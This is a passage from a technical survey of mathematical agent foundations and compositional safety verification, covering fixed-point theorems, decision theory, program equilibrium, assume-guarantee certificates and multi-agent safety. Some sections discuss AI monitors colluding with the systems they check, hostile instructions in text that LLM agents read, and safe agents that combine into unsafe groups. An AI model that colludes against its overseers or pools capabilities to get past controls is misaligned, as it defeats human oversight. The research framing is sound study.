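The agent can adopt another policy. After reading about x, it looks up what x does after reading about itself and does the opposite. This gives D, D, C, which differs from policy a in the first column, b in the second and c in the third, so the new policy isn't in the table. If we add a row and column for it, the same method applied to the longer diagonal gives another missing policy. An agent with two possible outputs therefore can't contain a complete table of its own predictions if it can do the opposite of what the table predicts.

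Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, derives many classical paradoxes and incompleteness theorems from Lawvere's scheme, and reads them as limitations rather than true paradoxes. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, shows that for ordinary sets, a complete table exists only if there is exactly one possible output. But the theorem holds in any category with products, and in other categories a complete table needs rows only for that category's arrows.

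Suppose instead that the output is a probability p of choosing C, and that every rule is continuous, so that small changes in what an agent reads cause small changes in p. The rule "do the opposite" becomes p ↦ 1 − p, which leaves p = ½ unchanged. Every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem no longer rules out a complete table, but it doesn't show that one exists. MIRI researchers posed the existence of such a table as an open problem, and later work ruled it out for the best-behaved topological spaces.

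### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use randomness similarly for computer programs. They imagine an *oracle*, a device that a program can consult about other programs, including those that consult the same oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

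Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above ½, 1 − q would be below ½ and the oracle would always have to answer no, so q would be 0. If q were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so q would be 1. The only consistent value is q = ½, the fixed point of p ↦ 1 − p. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

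An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. It asks whether a certain program outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, where the program is built to do so with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

This probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. If action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375. This is below ½, so the oracle returns "no" and the agent takes action 0.

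The environment is also a program, and it may contain other agents of the same kind. An open game needs a special box for each player, but here players are modeled the same way as any other part of the environment. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time, and the oracle supplies the randomness.

No ordinary computer can serve as a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some of these oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that an algorithm can revise its answers so that they approach the right ones, though it may never know how close it is. The paper also identifies a weakness in the reflective-oracle approach, which requires all players to use the same oracle. This requirement is hard to justify for AI systems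 built by different companies.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An agent may also have to model others who are modelling it. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) describes a player's *nth-order belief* as a probability distribution over the other player's strategies and all of their lower-order beliefs. The list of orders never ends, but a coalgebra, the kind of unfolding rule used for endless games, can represent it compactly. We give each player a set of *types*, T₁ and T₂, and each type a probability distribution over the facts S and the other player's types:

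T₁ → Δ(S × T₂)

T₂ → Δ(S × T₁)

where Δ means "probability distributions over". Suppose Ann and Bob have one type each. Ann's type gives a coin a 75% chance of having landed heads, and Bob's gives it 50%. Unfolding Ann's type once gives her belief about the coin. Unfolding it again shows that she is sure Bob believes 50%, and a third time that she is sure Bob is sure she believes 75%. Two short rules thus produce beliefs of every order.

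The *universal type space* is a *final* coalgebra: every other type space has exactly one belief-preserving map into it. Types with the same beliefs at every order map to the same point. *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) cites a 2006 paper by Moss and Viglizzo that links type spaces to final coalgebras. *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (2008) shows that the universal space has a point for every hierarchy of beliefs.

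Like the continuous table, the universal space depends on a restriction. Players assign probabilities only to certain sets of possibilities, called *measurable* sets. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* (2006) proves that a universal space exists under suitable measurability conditions, and that none exists if every set must be measurable.

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a two-person paradox that shows what can go wrong without restrictions. Their players don't use probabilities and only consider states possible or impossible. Ann *believes* a claim if it holds in every state of Bob's that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if those are exactly the states in which it holds. Call Ann's state *seen* if she considers it possible that Bob considers that state possible, and *unseen* otherwise. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes her state is unseen, and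 she considers at least one state of Bob's possible. There are two cases:

- If her state is unseen, Bob considers it possible, because he considers every unseen state possible. Ann believes this about Bob, so her state is seen.
- If her state is seen, Bob considers it possible in some state that she considers possible. But there he considers only unseen states possible, so her state is unseen.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann can't be in such a state. Therefore, no model can contain a state for every assumption that its own first-order language can express.

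Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, reduce this argument to Lawvere's and extend it to belief chains of any length, such as "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes something". They also explain why the paradox disappears in languages without "not". The operations definable in such a language have fixed points, so its speakers can have complete models of each other, but they can't express "do the opposite".

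### Proofs about one's own proofs

Another way to predict an agent is to prove what it will do. *Löb's theorem* limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. If a system can prove □A → A, where □A means "A is provable", then it can prove A.

Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent that wants to trust a successor with the same axioms. To accept whatever the successor proves, the agent would have to prove □A → A for every statement A. By the theorem, it could then prove every statement, including false ones.

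The usual proof of the theorem relies on *Gödel coding*, which represents sentences and proofs as numbers, but the details of the code can hide the structure of the argument. Category theorists have tried to replace the code with a category that contains a version of itself. Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, traces this idea to unpublished work by André Joyal, which Van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel later tried to reconstruct.

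Alex Kavvos builds a version of Löb's theorem into the definition of *Gödel–Löb categories*. *Dual-Context Calculi for Modal Logic* (2016) requires every object in such a category to have *modal* fixed points. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) explains that if arrows are proofs, an ordinary fixed point for every arrow from A to A would yield a proof of every statement. Fixed points that have access to code as well as values give only Löb's rule.

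In a 2023 dissertation, Sridhar Ramesh derived the theorem from the structure of the category instead of assuming it. Ramesh's *geminal categories* contain internal versions of themselves, and they cover examples from both logic and programming. The original proof was intricate. Ikeda gives a simpler one that applies a general fixed-point theorem twice, and also derives a form of the theorem that the system can state about itself:

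□(□A → A) → □A

Löb's theorem also limits programs that run other programs. *Löb's Theorem*, a paper on formalising it in the programming language Agda, treats proofs as programs. If every program in a language halts and the theorem holds there, nobody can write an interpreter for that language in the language itself. An agent written in such a language couldn't simulate every other agent written in it. The categorical proofs make these limits easier to understand but don't remove them, so an agent still needs some other basis for trusting its successor.

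### Copies and predictors

The prisoner's dilemma from the section on open games shows what happens when one player mirrors the other's choice. When the players decide separately, both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that the players are two copies of the same program. We can draw one decision and a copying function that sends its output to both places in the payoff table. The player then has to compare only the outcomes in which the moves match:

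| Diagram | What the player holds fixed | Payoff from C | Payoff from D | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions | The other cooperates | 2 | 3 | D |
| Two decisions | The other defects | 0 | 1 | D |
| One copied decision | Nothing | 2 | 1 | C |

Both diagrams are valid open games with the same payoff table. They differ on whether the programs make one choice or two, and decision theorists disagree about this. *Causal decision theory* judges an action by what it causes. The choice on one computer doesn't cause the choice on the other, so causal decision theorists would draw two decisions. Someone who thinks the agent chooses the program's output, wherever the program runs, would draw one. This judgement has to be made before drawing the diagram, and the calculation that follows can't show whether it was right.

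Cartesian frames put the disagreement into a single table. Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that move choices across the boundary between agent and environment. If we move the second player into the agent and then out again, the states of the environment become rules for responding to the first player's move:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
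| First player cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First player defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Defecting is better in every column except "copy". A frame has no probabilities, so it can't tell the player how likely that column is.

Copies and predictors may also be imperfect. If the other player matches our move with probability r, whichever move we make, cooperating is worth 2r on average and defecting is worth 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better if r is above ¾. This calculation follows *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for.

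Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, express such reasoning in string diagrams. In a Markov category, processes can be random but can't fail. They allow failure and add a *comparator*, a box that takes two inputs and lets the process continue only if they are equal. Discarding the failed runs and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 amounts to updating on the inputs being equal.

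Their main example is *Newcomb's problem*. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing 1 unit of money. An accurate predictor has put 1,000 units in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The diagram represents the prediction and the action separately, and a comparator requires them to match. Given the match, taking only the closed box is worth 1,000 and taking both is worth 1, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the open box adds 1 whatever the prediction was.

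With the same comparator, cooperation would beat defection by 2 to 1 in the two-decision prisoner's dilemma. So drawing two decisions doesn't commit a modeller to defection. The answer also depends on whether we update on the match or hold the other player's move fixed.

The *smoking lesion* problem shows why some philosophers distrust evidential decision theory. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless and slightly pleasant. Smoking is evidence of the gene, so evidential decision theory recommends against it, even though abstaining can't change whether a person has the gene. Di Lavore and Román argue that their diagrams make the assumptions behind such disagreements explicit. They leave a full comparison with causal decision theory to future work.

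The modeller still has to tell the agent that its choice and the other one match. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which doesn't use category theory, agents learn this themselves. Each agent predicts its own actions together with its observations, as parts of one universe. If another agent resembles it, its model of itself also helps it predict the other, which the paper argues can lead to cooperation. A learned correlation could replace the modeller's comparator, but the agent would still need a decision theory to decide how to use it.

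### Programs that read each other

Programs can also cooperate without being treated as a single decision. In *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. A player who switches to another program while the other keeps CliqueBot earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

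CliqueBot would defect against a program that differed from it by a single space. DupocBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. When two DupocBots meet, each seems to need a proof that the other has already found a proof. Let A be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If A has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so □A → A is provable, and by Löb's theorem A is provable too. Because the search has a length limit, the full argument uses a bounded version of the theorem, and the two cooperate if the limit is high enough.

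Program equilibrium differs from copying a decision. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that it does not guarantee that the programs would still have matched if one player had chosen differently. A player who considers switching from CliqueBot to a program that always defects holds the other player's CliqueBot fixed, as causal decision theory requires. The player does better by keeping CliqueBot, because the other CliqueBot would detect a different program and defect.

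Cooperation between programs isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems assigned to check other AI systems, where cooperation can mean collusion against the people in charge. They extend the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more information led to more cooperation, so limiting what AI systems know about each other might make collusion harder. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models that write Python programs for such games.

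Nobody appears to have published a treatment of program equilibrium in open games. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that each program has information about the other's output while it decides. This is one obstacle, because open games exclude such loops.

A modeller could avoid the loop by making each player an ordinary decision whose options are programs. The payoff function would then run the two programs and look up the resulting payoffs. For programs that always halt, the Nash equilibria of this open game are the program equilibria. But all the reading and proving would take place inside the payoff function, which the theory of open games treats as a single unit.

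## Safety certificates that compose

DupocBot searches for a proof about one particular opponent. Engineers who build systems from components need proofs they can reuse, because a component may end up in a system that nobody has designed yet. Few components behave well no matter what they are connected to, so a reusable proof has to state what the component needs from its surroundings.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* gives each component an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds as long as the assumption does. Capucci and Myers credit the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport trace the first strong theorem about combining these assumptions and guarantees to Misra and Chandy in 1981. In 1984, Pnueli was the first to write them in temporal logic, a language for claims about what always or eventually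 happens.

The assumptions are often circular. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, two processes repeatedly copy each other's output, and both outputs start at 0. Each process guarantees that its output stays at 0 as long as the other's does. The first process to change its output would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, so both outputs stay at 0. Each process also guarantees that its output will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is, but neither output ever reaches 1. The earlier argument doesn't apply here, because an output's failure to reach 1 doesn't happen at any particular moment, so neither process fails first. Circular arguments therefore work for *safety properties*, which can only fail at a definite moment, but can go wrong for *liveness properties*, which require something to happen eventually.

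### A certificate for one machine

To certify a Moore machine with readout r and update u, we choose a condition φ that picks out the safe states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs. The certificate is a proof of two implications:

φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(r(s))

In words, a permitted input takes a safe state to a safe state, and the output in a safe state meets the guarantee. If the machine starts in a safe state and receives only permitted inputs, it stays safe forever. A bad input cannot make the output violate the guarantee until the next step at the earliest, and circular arguments depend on this delay.

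Here are two machines whose states and inputs are non-negative numbers. Each machine outputs its state.

| | Machine one | Machine two |
|---|---|---|
| Update | s ↦ s/2 + a | t ↦ t/2 + s/4 |
| Safe states | s ≤ 4 | t ≤ 2 |
| Assumption | a ≤ 2 | s ≤ 4 |
| Guarantee | s ≤ 4 | t ≤ 2 |
| Largest possible next state | 4/2 + 2 = 4 | 2/2 + 4/4 = 2 |

The last row proves the first implication for each machine, and the second holds because the guarantee is the same as the safety condition.

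In April 2026, Capucci and Myers observed in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that the two implications have almost the same form as the functions u and r. There is a category whose objects are sets with a condition on their elements, and whose arrows are functions that send every element meeting the first set's condition to an element meeting the second's. The first implication means that u is an arrow in this category, and the second means that r is. A certified Moore machine is therefore a Moore machine built from sets with conditions instead of plain sets. Myers had announced a talk on the algebra of such certificates a year earlier, in *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning* (2025).

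This observation saves work because the general theory already covers how Moore machines join and map to one another. Applying that theory to sets with conditions gives two proof rules.

### Joining certified parts

The first rule concerns wiring. Let o be the outputs of all the parts and j the input from outside. A wiring diagram, as a lens, gives the whole the output w(o) and the parts the inputs w′(o, j). It has its own certificate if

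guarantees of the parts hold for o ⇒ guarantee of the whole holds for w(o)

guarantees of the parts hold for o, and assumption of the whole holds for j ⇒ assumptions of the parts hold for w′(o, j)

If the wiring and all the parts have certificates, so does the whole, and its safe states are those in which every part is safe. This is because safe parts give outputs that meet their guarantees. These outputs and a permitted outside input together give every part a permitted input, so every part's next state is safe.

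To join our two machines, we feed s into machine two, supply a from outside and output t. The joined machine assumes a ≤ 2 and guarantees t ≤ 2. Its parts guarantee s ≤ 4 and t ≤ 2, which includes the guarantee of the joined machine. The parts assume a ≤ 2, which the joined machine also assumes, and s ≤ 4, which is one of their guarantees. The joined machine therefore keeps s ≤ 4 and t ≤ 2 as long as a ≤ 2.

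We checked the wiring without looking at how either machine updates its state. This saves work in larger systems. Ten machines with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but checking each machine separately covers only 1,000 states. We can also replace a machine with any other that has the same certificate, without rechecking the rest.

Suppose machine two's certificate instead requires s ≤ 3. The certificate is still valid, because smaller inputs only make the next state smaller. But machine one guarantees only s ≤ 4, which does not imply s ≤ 3, so the wiring has no certificate and the rule no longer applies. The joined machine has not changed and still keeps t at or below 2, as already shown, so a failed check does not prove that the machine is unsafe.

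A failed wiring check can also be a sign of danger, though. If s ≤ 3, machine two can also guarantee the stricter limit t ≤ 1.5, because 1.5/2 + 3/4 = 1.5. The wiring check fails as before, but now the whole system can break the limit. If s is 4 and t is 1.5, the next value of t is 1.75. We have to look at the machines again to tell which case we are in. We might prove that machine two tolerates s ≤ 4, or restrict the outside input to a ≤ 1.5, which lets machine one guarantee s ≤ 3.

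The rule also allows loops. If we feed t back into machine one as a, each machine's guarantee supplies the other's assumption, and the pair stays within its limits with no assumption about the outside world. The same argument fails for a liveness property, as in Abadi and Lamport's example. Each machine's state shrinks towards 0 if its input does, but if the loop starts with s = 4 and t = 2, it keeps those values forever.

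For a random machine, we have to decide what makes a probability distribution over next states safe. If we require every possible next state to be safe, the certificates compose. They don't compose if we only require the next state to be safe with probability at least 99%, because two independent parts that just meet this standard are both safe only about 98% of the time, so the whole fails it.

### Carrying a certificate along a simulation

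The second rule uses the maps between systems described in the section on interfaces. If a detailed machine maps to a simple one that has a certificate, then the detailed machine has one too. The detailed machine's safe states are those that the map sends to safe states of the simple machine.

Suppose machine one is a simplified model of two water tanks, and s is their total volume. At each step, each tank loses half its water, and all the new water, a, flows into the first. The total then follows s ↦ s/2 + a, so adding the two volumes is a map from the two-tank system to machine one. It follows that the total stays at or below 4 if a never exceeds 2, however the water is divided between the tanks.

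The rule requires an exact map. If the second tank loses 60% of its water instead of half, the total is never higher than before, so the limit still holds. But the next total now depends on how the water is divided, so adding the volumes is no longer a map and the rule doesn't apply. A conservative simplified model would need a looser notion of simulation.

A trajectory is also a map, from a clock to the machine, so the second rule applies to individual runs. It gives the clock a certificate that if the state at tick n is safe and the input is permitted, then the state at tick n + 1 is safe. Capucci and Myers had to generalise their construction slightly for this rule. A map can translate inputs differently depending on the current output, so the assumption about inputs must be allowed to depend on the output too.

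### Stability and slack

A limit such as s ≤ 4 doesn't establish whether a disturbed system will return to rest. To prove that it will, control engineers often use a *Lyapunov function*. This function assigns each state a number that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and that falls as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. The proof doesn't require solving the system's differential equation.

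Inputs can keep pushing a system away from rest. In 1989 Eduardo Sontag introduced *input-to-state stability* for this situation. A system has this property if its distance from rest is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting point and fades over time, and the other depends on the largest input. To prove it, we can look for a Lyapunov function φ and a function α, zero only for a zero input, such that

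rate of change of φ(x) ≤ α(a) − φ(x)

A weaker pull back towards rest would also work, as long as it grows without limit when φ(x) does. In the categorical version, α replaces the assumption about inputs and φ replaces the safety condition. Both return numbers instead of yes or no.

For example, let x change at the rate −x + a, and let y change at the rate −y + x/2. With x² and y² as Lyapunov functions, we get

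rate of change of x² = 2x(a − x) ≤ a² − x²

rate of change of y² = 2y(x/2 − y) ≤ x²/4 − y²

When the first system feeds the second, we can use x² + y² for the whole. Adding the inequalities gives

rate of change of x² + y² ≤ a² − ¾x² − y² ≤ a² − ¾(x² + y²)

On its own, x² had a pull of −x². A quarter of that pull now offsets the disturbance that x causes in y. Capucci and Myers call this amount the *slack*. Slacks add up as we make more connections, and the stability proof works only if they leave some of the original pull.

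Suppose we also replace a with y/2, so that each system disturbs the other. The slack is still a quarter, and both systems settle. If we strengthen both connections from ½ to 2, the slack rises to 4 and the proof fails. This time the combined system is also unstable. Starting from x = y = 1, both values grow without limit, although each system is still input-to-state stable on its own.

This check, too, can fail when the system is stable. If x affects y with strength 2 but y doesn't affect x, the pair is stable, but the slack is again 4. Replacing y² with y²/16 reduces the slack to 1/4, and the proof then works. Whether the rule succeeds can therefore depend on which Lyapunov functions the engineer chose.

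Capucci and Myers construct the version for differential equations separately and prove that it obeys the same two rules. It doesn't follow from the observation about sets with conditions, because a lens has nowhere to record slack. The second rule is stricter here, since a map may send only the resting point of one system to the resting point of the other. A simplified model therefore can't ignore a variable completely. Otherwise the ignored variable could grow without limit while the simplified model looked stable.

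Engineers also compose Lyapunov functions without category theory. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) does this for systems whose equations are unknown. It constructs a Lyapunov function for each subsystem from a single recorded trajectory, then combines these functions using a *small-gain* condition, which limits how strongly the subsystems affect one another. The method also designs the controllers, and its results extend to networks with up to 2,000 state variables.

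### Finding certificates

Capucci and Myers offer an algebra of certificates, not a working model checker (a program that tests whether a system meets its specification), and leave implementations to future work. Their rules also take φ, α and γ as given, though finding them is often the hardest part. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta noted in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) that there was little work on this problem.

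For networks of linear systems, Ghasemi and colleagues treat the limits in the assumptions and guarantees as adjustable numbers and measure how far the guarantees fall short of the assumptions. In our example, a guarantee of s ≤ 4 is too loose by 1 for an assumption of s ≤ 3. Their measure is convex, so a search that keeps reducing it can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) search for conditions like φ in distributed protocols. An *inductive invariant* is a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and implies the safety property. Invariants for a whole protocol tend to be large and hard to find, so Dardik and Kang find a smaller one for each component and join them with "and". They tested the method on the two-phase commit protocol, which databases use to agree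 on whether to carry out a transaction, and on an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB. No existing automatic method could handle the MongoDB protocol, but they found an invariant for it with some human guidance.

Other researchers use neural networks to propose certificates. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, trains networks on samples of a system's behaviour. A solver then checks the resulting certificate against the full model, so the proof doesn't depend on trusting the training. The system being verified can also be a neural network. The CoVeNN framework, from *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, splits the verification of a large network into smaller problems and computes the assumptions by repeated refinement.

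The most direct comparison with Capucci and Myers's rules is Pacti, an open-source tool for calculating with assume-guarantee contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended it to contracts about the start of a run, every step, and events that must keep recurring. Capucci and Myers's rules are used to check a proposed assumption and guarantee for the whole, while Pacti calculates them from the parts. Pacti can also work backwards to find the contract for a missing part.

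Narter and colleagues demonstrate this on an emergency braking system. A supervisor sends the vehicle a target speed, and one second later the vehicle's speed is within 0.5 metres per second of that target. The aim is to stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle. If the obstacle is 4 metres away, the vehicle may travel at no more than 3 metres per second, so a target of 2.5 or less is sufficient. Given the vehicle's contract and the overall aim, the tool derives what the supervisor must guarantee.

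These calculations remove the internal variables from the result, which can be slow. In one family of tests with yes-or-no variables, removing two took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes. The method also loses some precision because it keeps its answers in a simple form. In one example, it returns a requirement that nothing can satisfy, although the exact requirement can be satisfied. As with the wiring rule, a negative result may therefore be due to the method rather than the system.

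Pacti's recurring events are liveness properties, which Capucci and Myers's rules don't yet cover. Capucci and Myers plan to cover them by coupling a system to an automaton that tracks the specification, then finding a function like a Lyapunov function for the pair. But their rules already apply to ordinary machines, random machines and differential equations, and include a way to transfer certificates between models.

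### Agents that learn

Contracts can also give learning agents more freedom. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. Each agent has a *shield*, which blocks its unsafe actions. If the shields allow only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, they must forbid 1 to both agents. But the team's reward may be highest when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If the second agent's contract commits it to 0, the first agent's shield can safely allow 1.

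This example comes from *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026). The method certifies all the agents' contracts together, so the agents can rely on one another in a circle. The agents then learn which certified contract yields the most reward, and they remain safe while they learn. Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. The guarantee requires a finite model of the environment that is accurate about safety, which is much easier to get for a small simulated world than for an AI agent on the internet.

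### Certifying the wrong thing

All of these methods depend on a correct specification. If our water tanks overflow at 3, a proof that s ≤ 4 does not rule out an overflow. A certificate can also hold without guaranteeing anything. If no state counts as safe, both implications hold for every machine because their premises are never true. The first implication also holds trivially if no input can meet the assumption. We therefore also have to check that the system starts in a safe state and that its surroundings can meet the assumption.

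*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces don't preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. If machine one reports litres and machine two reads the number as gallons, the wiring check still passes, because the condition s ≤ 4 is written the same way for both. The risk is greater when the signal comes from a neural network. The braking contracts refer to the distance to an obstacle, but a car has only a sensor's estimate.

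Contracts for language models are even harder to write. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an assume-guarantee contract for each agent in a group, but finds no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents. These agents read text from users, websites and other agents. The assumption that this text contains no malicious instructions is easy to write in English, but a proof needs it stated as a precise condition on strings of characters. The agent's designers would then have to show that every string meeting that condition leads to a safe state.

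## When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Developers who can't write a contract for a language-model agent can still test the agent on its own. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call a property compositional if a group has it whenever every member has it alone. This is stricter than the sense used so far, which also allows facts about how the parts connect. Tests of single agents can show that a group has a property only if the property is compositional in this stricter sense. This matters for at least four properties that alignment researchers care about: having a goal, being harmless, being honest or keeping secrets, and accepting correction.

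### Groups of maximisers

Ghani and colleagues note that a pair of maximising agents, treated as one agent, is "not necessarily maximising". Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, where both players defect although a single agent making both moves would cooperate. This leaves a loophole, because the pair might simply have an odd goal, such as a taste for defection. We can close it by swapping two of the payoffs:

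| | Both cooperate | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Both defect | Only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | Both defect |
| Swapped version | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | Both cooperate |

In the swapped version, cooperating always earns a player 2 more than defecting, so both players cooperate, whereas in the original game both defect. Each of these two outcomes has the same payoffs in both games, so an agent with a fixed ranking of outcomes could not switch from one to the other. The pair does switch, so no ranking of outcomes explains its behaviour.

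Giving the players a common goal doesn't always help. In the earlier left-or-right game, two players with the same payoff could get stuck at the worse of two equilibria.

The converse fails too, because a group can maximise expected utility when its members individually do not. The essay *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* considers group members who share a goal but have to decide separately, using the same procedure. Its example is two traders who pool their returns. A simpler case is two flatmates who want exactly one carton of milk and can't contact each other. If their shared rule is to buy, they get two cartons, and if it is not to buy, they get none. If each tosses a coin, they get exactly one carton half the time. The best shared rule is therefore to randomise, but someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss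 to both of its possible results.

So we can't infer whether a group has a goal from the goals of its individual agents, and the reverse inference fails as well. These examples disprove the general rule, but they don't show how often real groups of AI agents lack a stable goal. Even if each agent's goal is clear, there may be no answer when an auditor asks what the group is trying to achieve.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

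*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera 2026) describes an agent by its capabilities, together with rules for gaining more. Each rule lists some capabilities and what they jointly make possible. To find everything a group can reach, we pool its members' capabilities and keep adding whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. The group is safe if this process never adds a forbidden capability.

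The smallest failure needs three capabilities and one rule. Suppose one agent can draft payments, another can approve them, and the forbidden capability is sending money without a person's involvement. The only rule is

draft and approve ⇒ send money unsupervised

Each agent is safe alone because the rule applies only to the pair, which reaches the forbidden capability. Removing capabilities from a safe group always leaves it safe, but merging two safe groups can produce an unsafe one.

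Spera emphasises that the failure needs a rule with at least two inputs. This is true if all the agents share one fixed set of rules. If they also bring their own rules, single-input rules are enough to cause it, as in the earlier example where two authorities pooled their contact data and found a chain that neither had seen.

The mathematics is not new, and Spera points to the same effect in logic, Petri nets and computer security. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents and estimate how common the dependencies behind it are. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier capabilities together. This figure measures how often such dependencies occur, not how often safe agents become dangerous when combined.

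### What it costs to restore safety

We could give the drafting agent an assume-guarantee certificate, which states that it is harmless as long as no other agent in the system can approve payments. The approving agent violates that assumption, so a check catches the problem before anyone connects the two. But the assumption covers every other agent in the system, so someone has to know what each one can do and check again whenever an agent joins or gets a new tool.

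This check is quick for a known group. We pool the capabilities and apply the rules once, which takes time roughly proportional to the total size of the rules. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the rules into Datalog, a language for querying databases. Existing database methods can then update the results after a change without starting again.

Checking every possible group in advance is harder. Spera proposes listing the *minimal unsafe sets*, which are unsafe but become safe if we remove any one capability. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of these sets. The definition gives a fast way to test whether a given set belongs on the list: apply the rules to the set, then apply them again with each capability removed in turn. Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete, but that can't be right if, as most computer scientists believe,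 coNP-complete problems have no fast solution. The difficulty is that the list can be very long. If a forbidden result requires 20 steps and there are two ways to do each, the list has more than a million entries.

A developer could avoid this danger by forbidding every agent to approve payments. Any number of agents that follow this rule are safe together, but people then have to approve every payment. Every test that checks agents one at a time has this kind of trade-off. Two drafting agents are safe together, and so are two approving agents, so a test that allows every safe pair must accept both kinds of agent. It then also allows the dangerous pair of one drafting agent and one approving agent.

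Franco and Gershenson prove this for programs that exchange messages. In their example, each sender transmits a number, and each receiver runs a forbidden program only if it gets the number it is waiting for. A sender and a receiver with different numbers are safe together, so an exact test has to accept every sender and every receiver, including those whose numbers match.

Keeping the agents simple doesn't solve the problem either. Franco and Gershenson arrange simple agents in a row, each remembering only its last four entries, and let each agent act as one cell in a computer's memory. An agent updates its cell after receiving messages from its neighbours, so the row carries out a computation. We can check each agent completely in a fixed amount of time, but deciding whether the row ever makes a forbidden request is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can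 solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

These are worst cases. Franco and Gershenson argue that no method can verify all safe agents, not that safe agents are impossible. They conjecture that agents with different safety certificates will commonly produce dangerous results together. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, claims that making individual models safer can make whole systems more dangerous, because developers then skip other protections. It compares a model to a bank teller who follows every rule while unknowingly taking part in a fraud, and argues for controls on the system, such as separating agents by function. Its claim is also a conjecture, since it offers no data on whether safer models lead developers to drop such controls.

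Even a complete check covers only the rules someone has written down. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a payment that an agent records as within budget, although the service charges extra fees. The proof about the record is valid, but the buyer loses money. Someone has to establish that the record matches the world, and the parties need to agree on who is responsible if it doesn't.

### Secrets and honest reports

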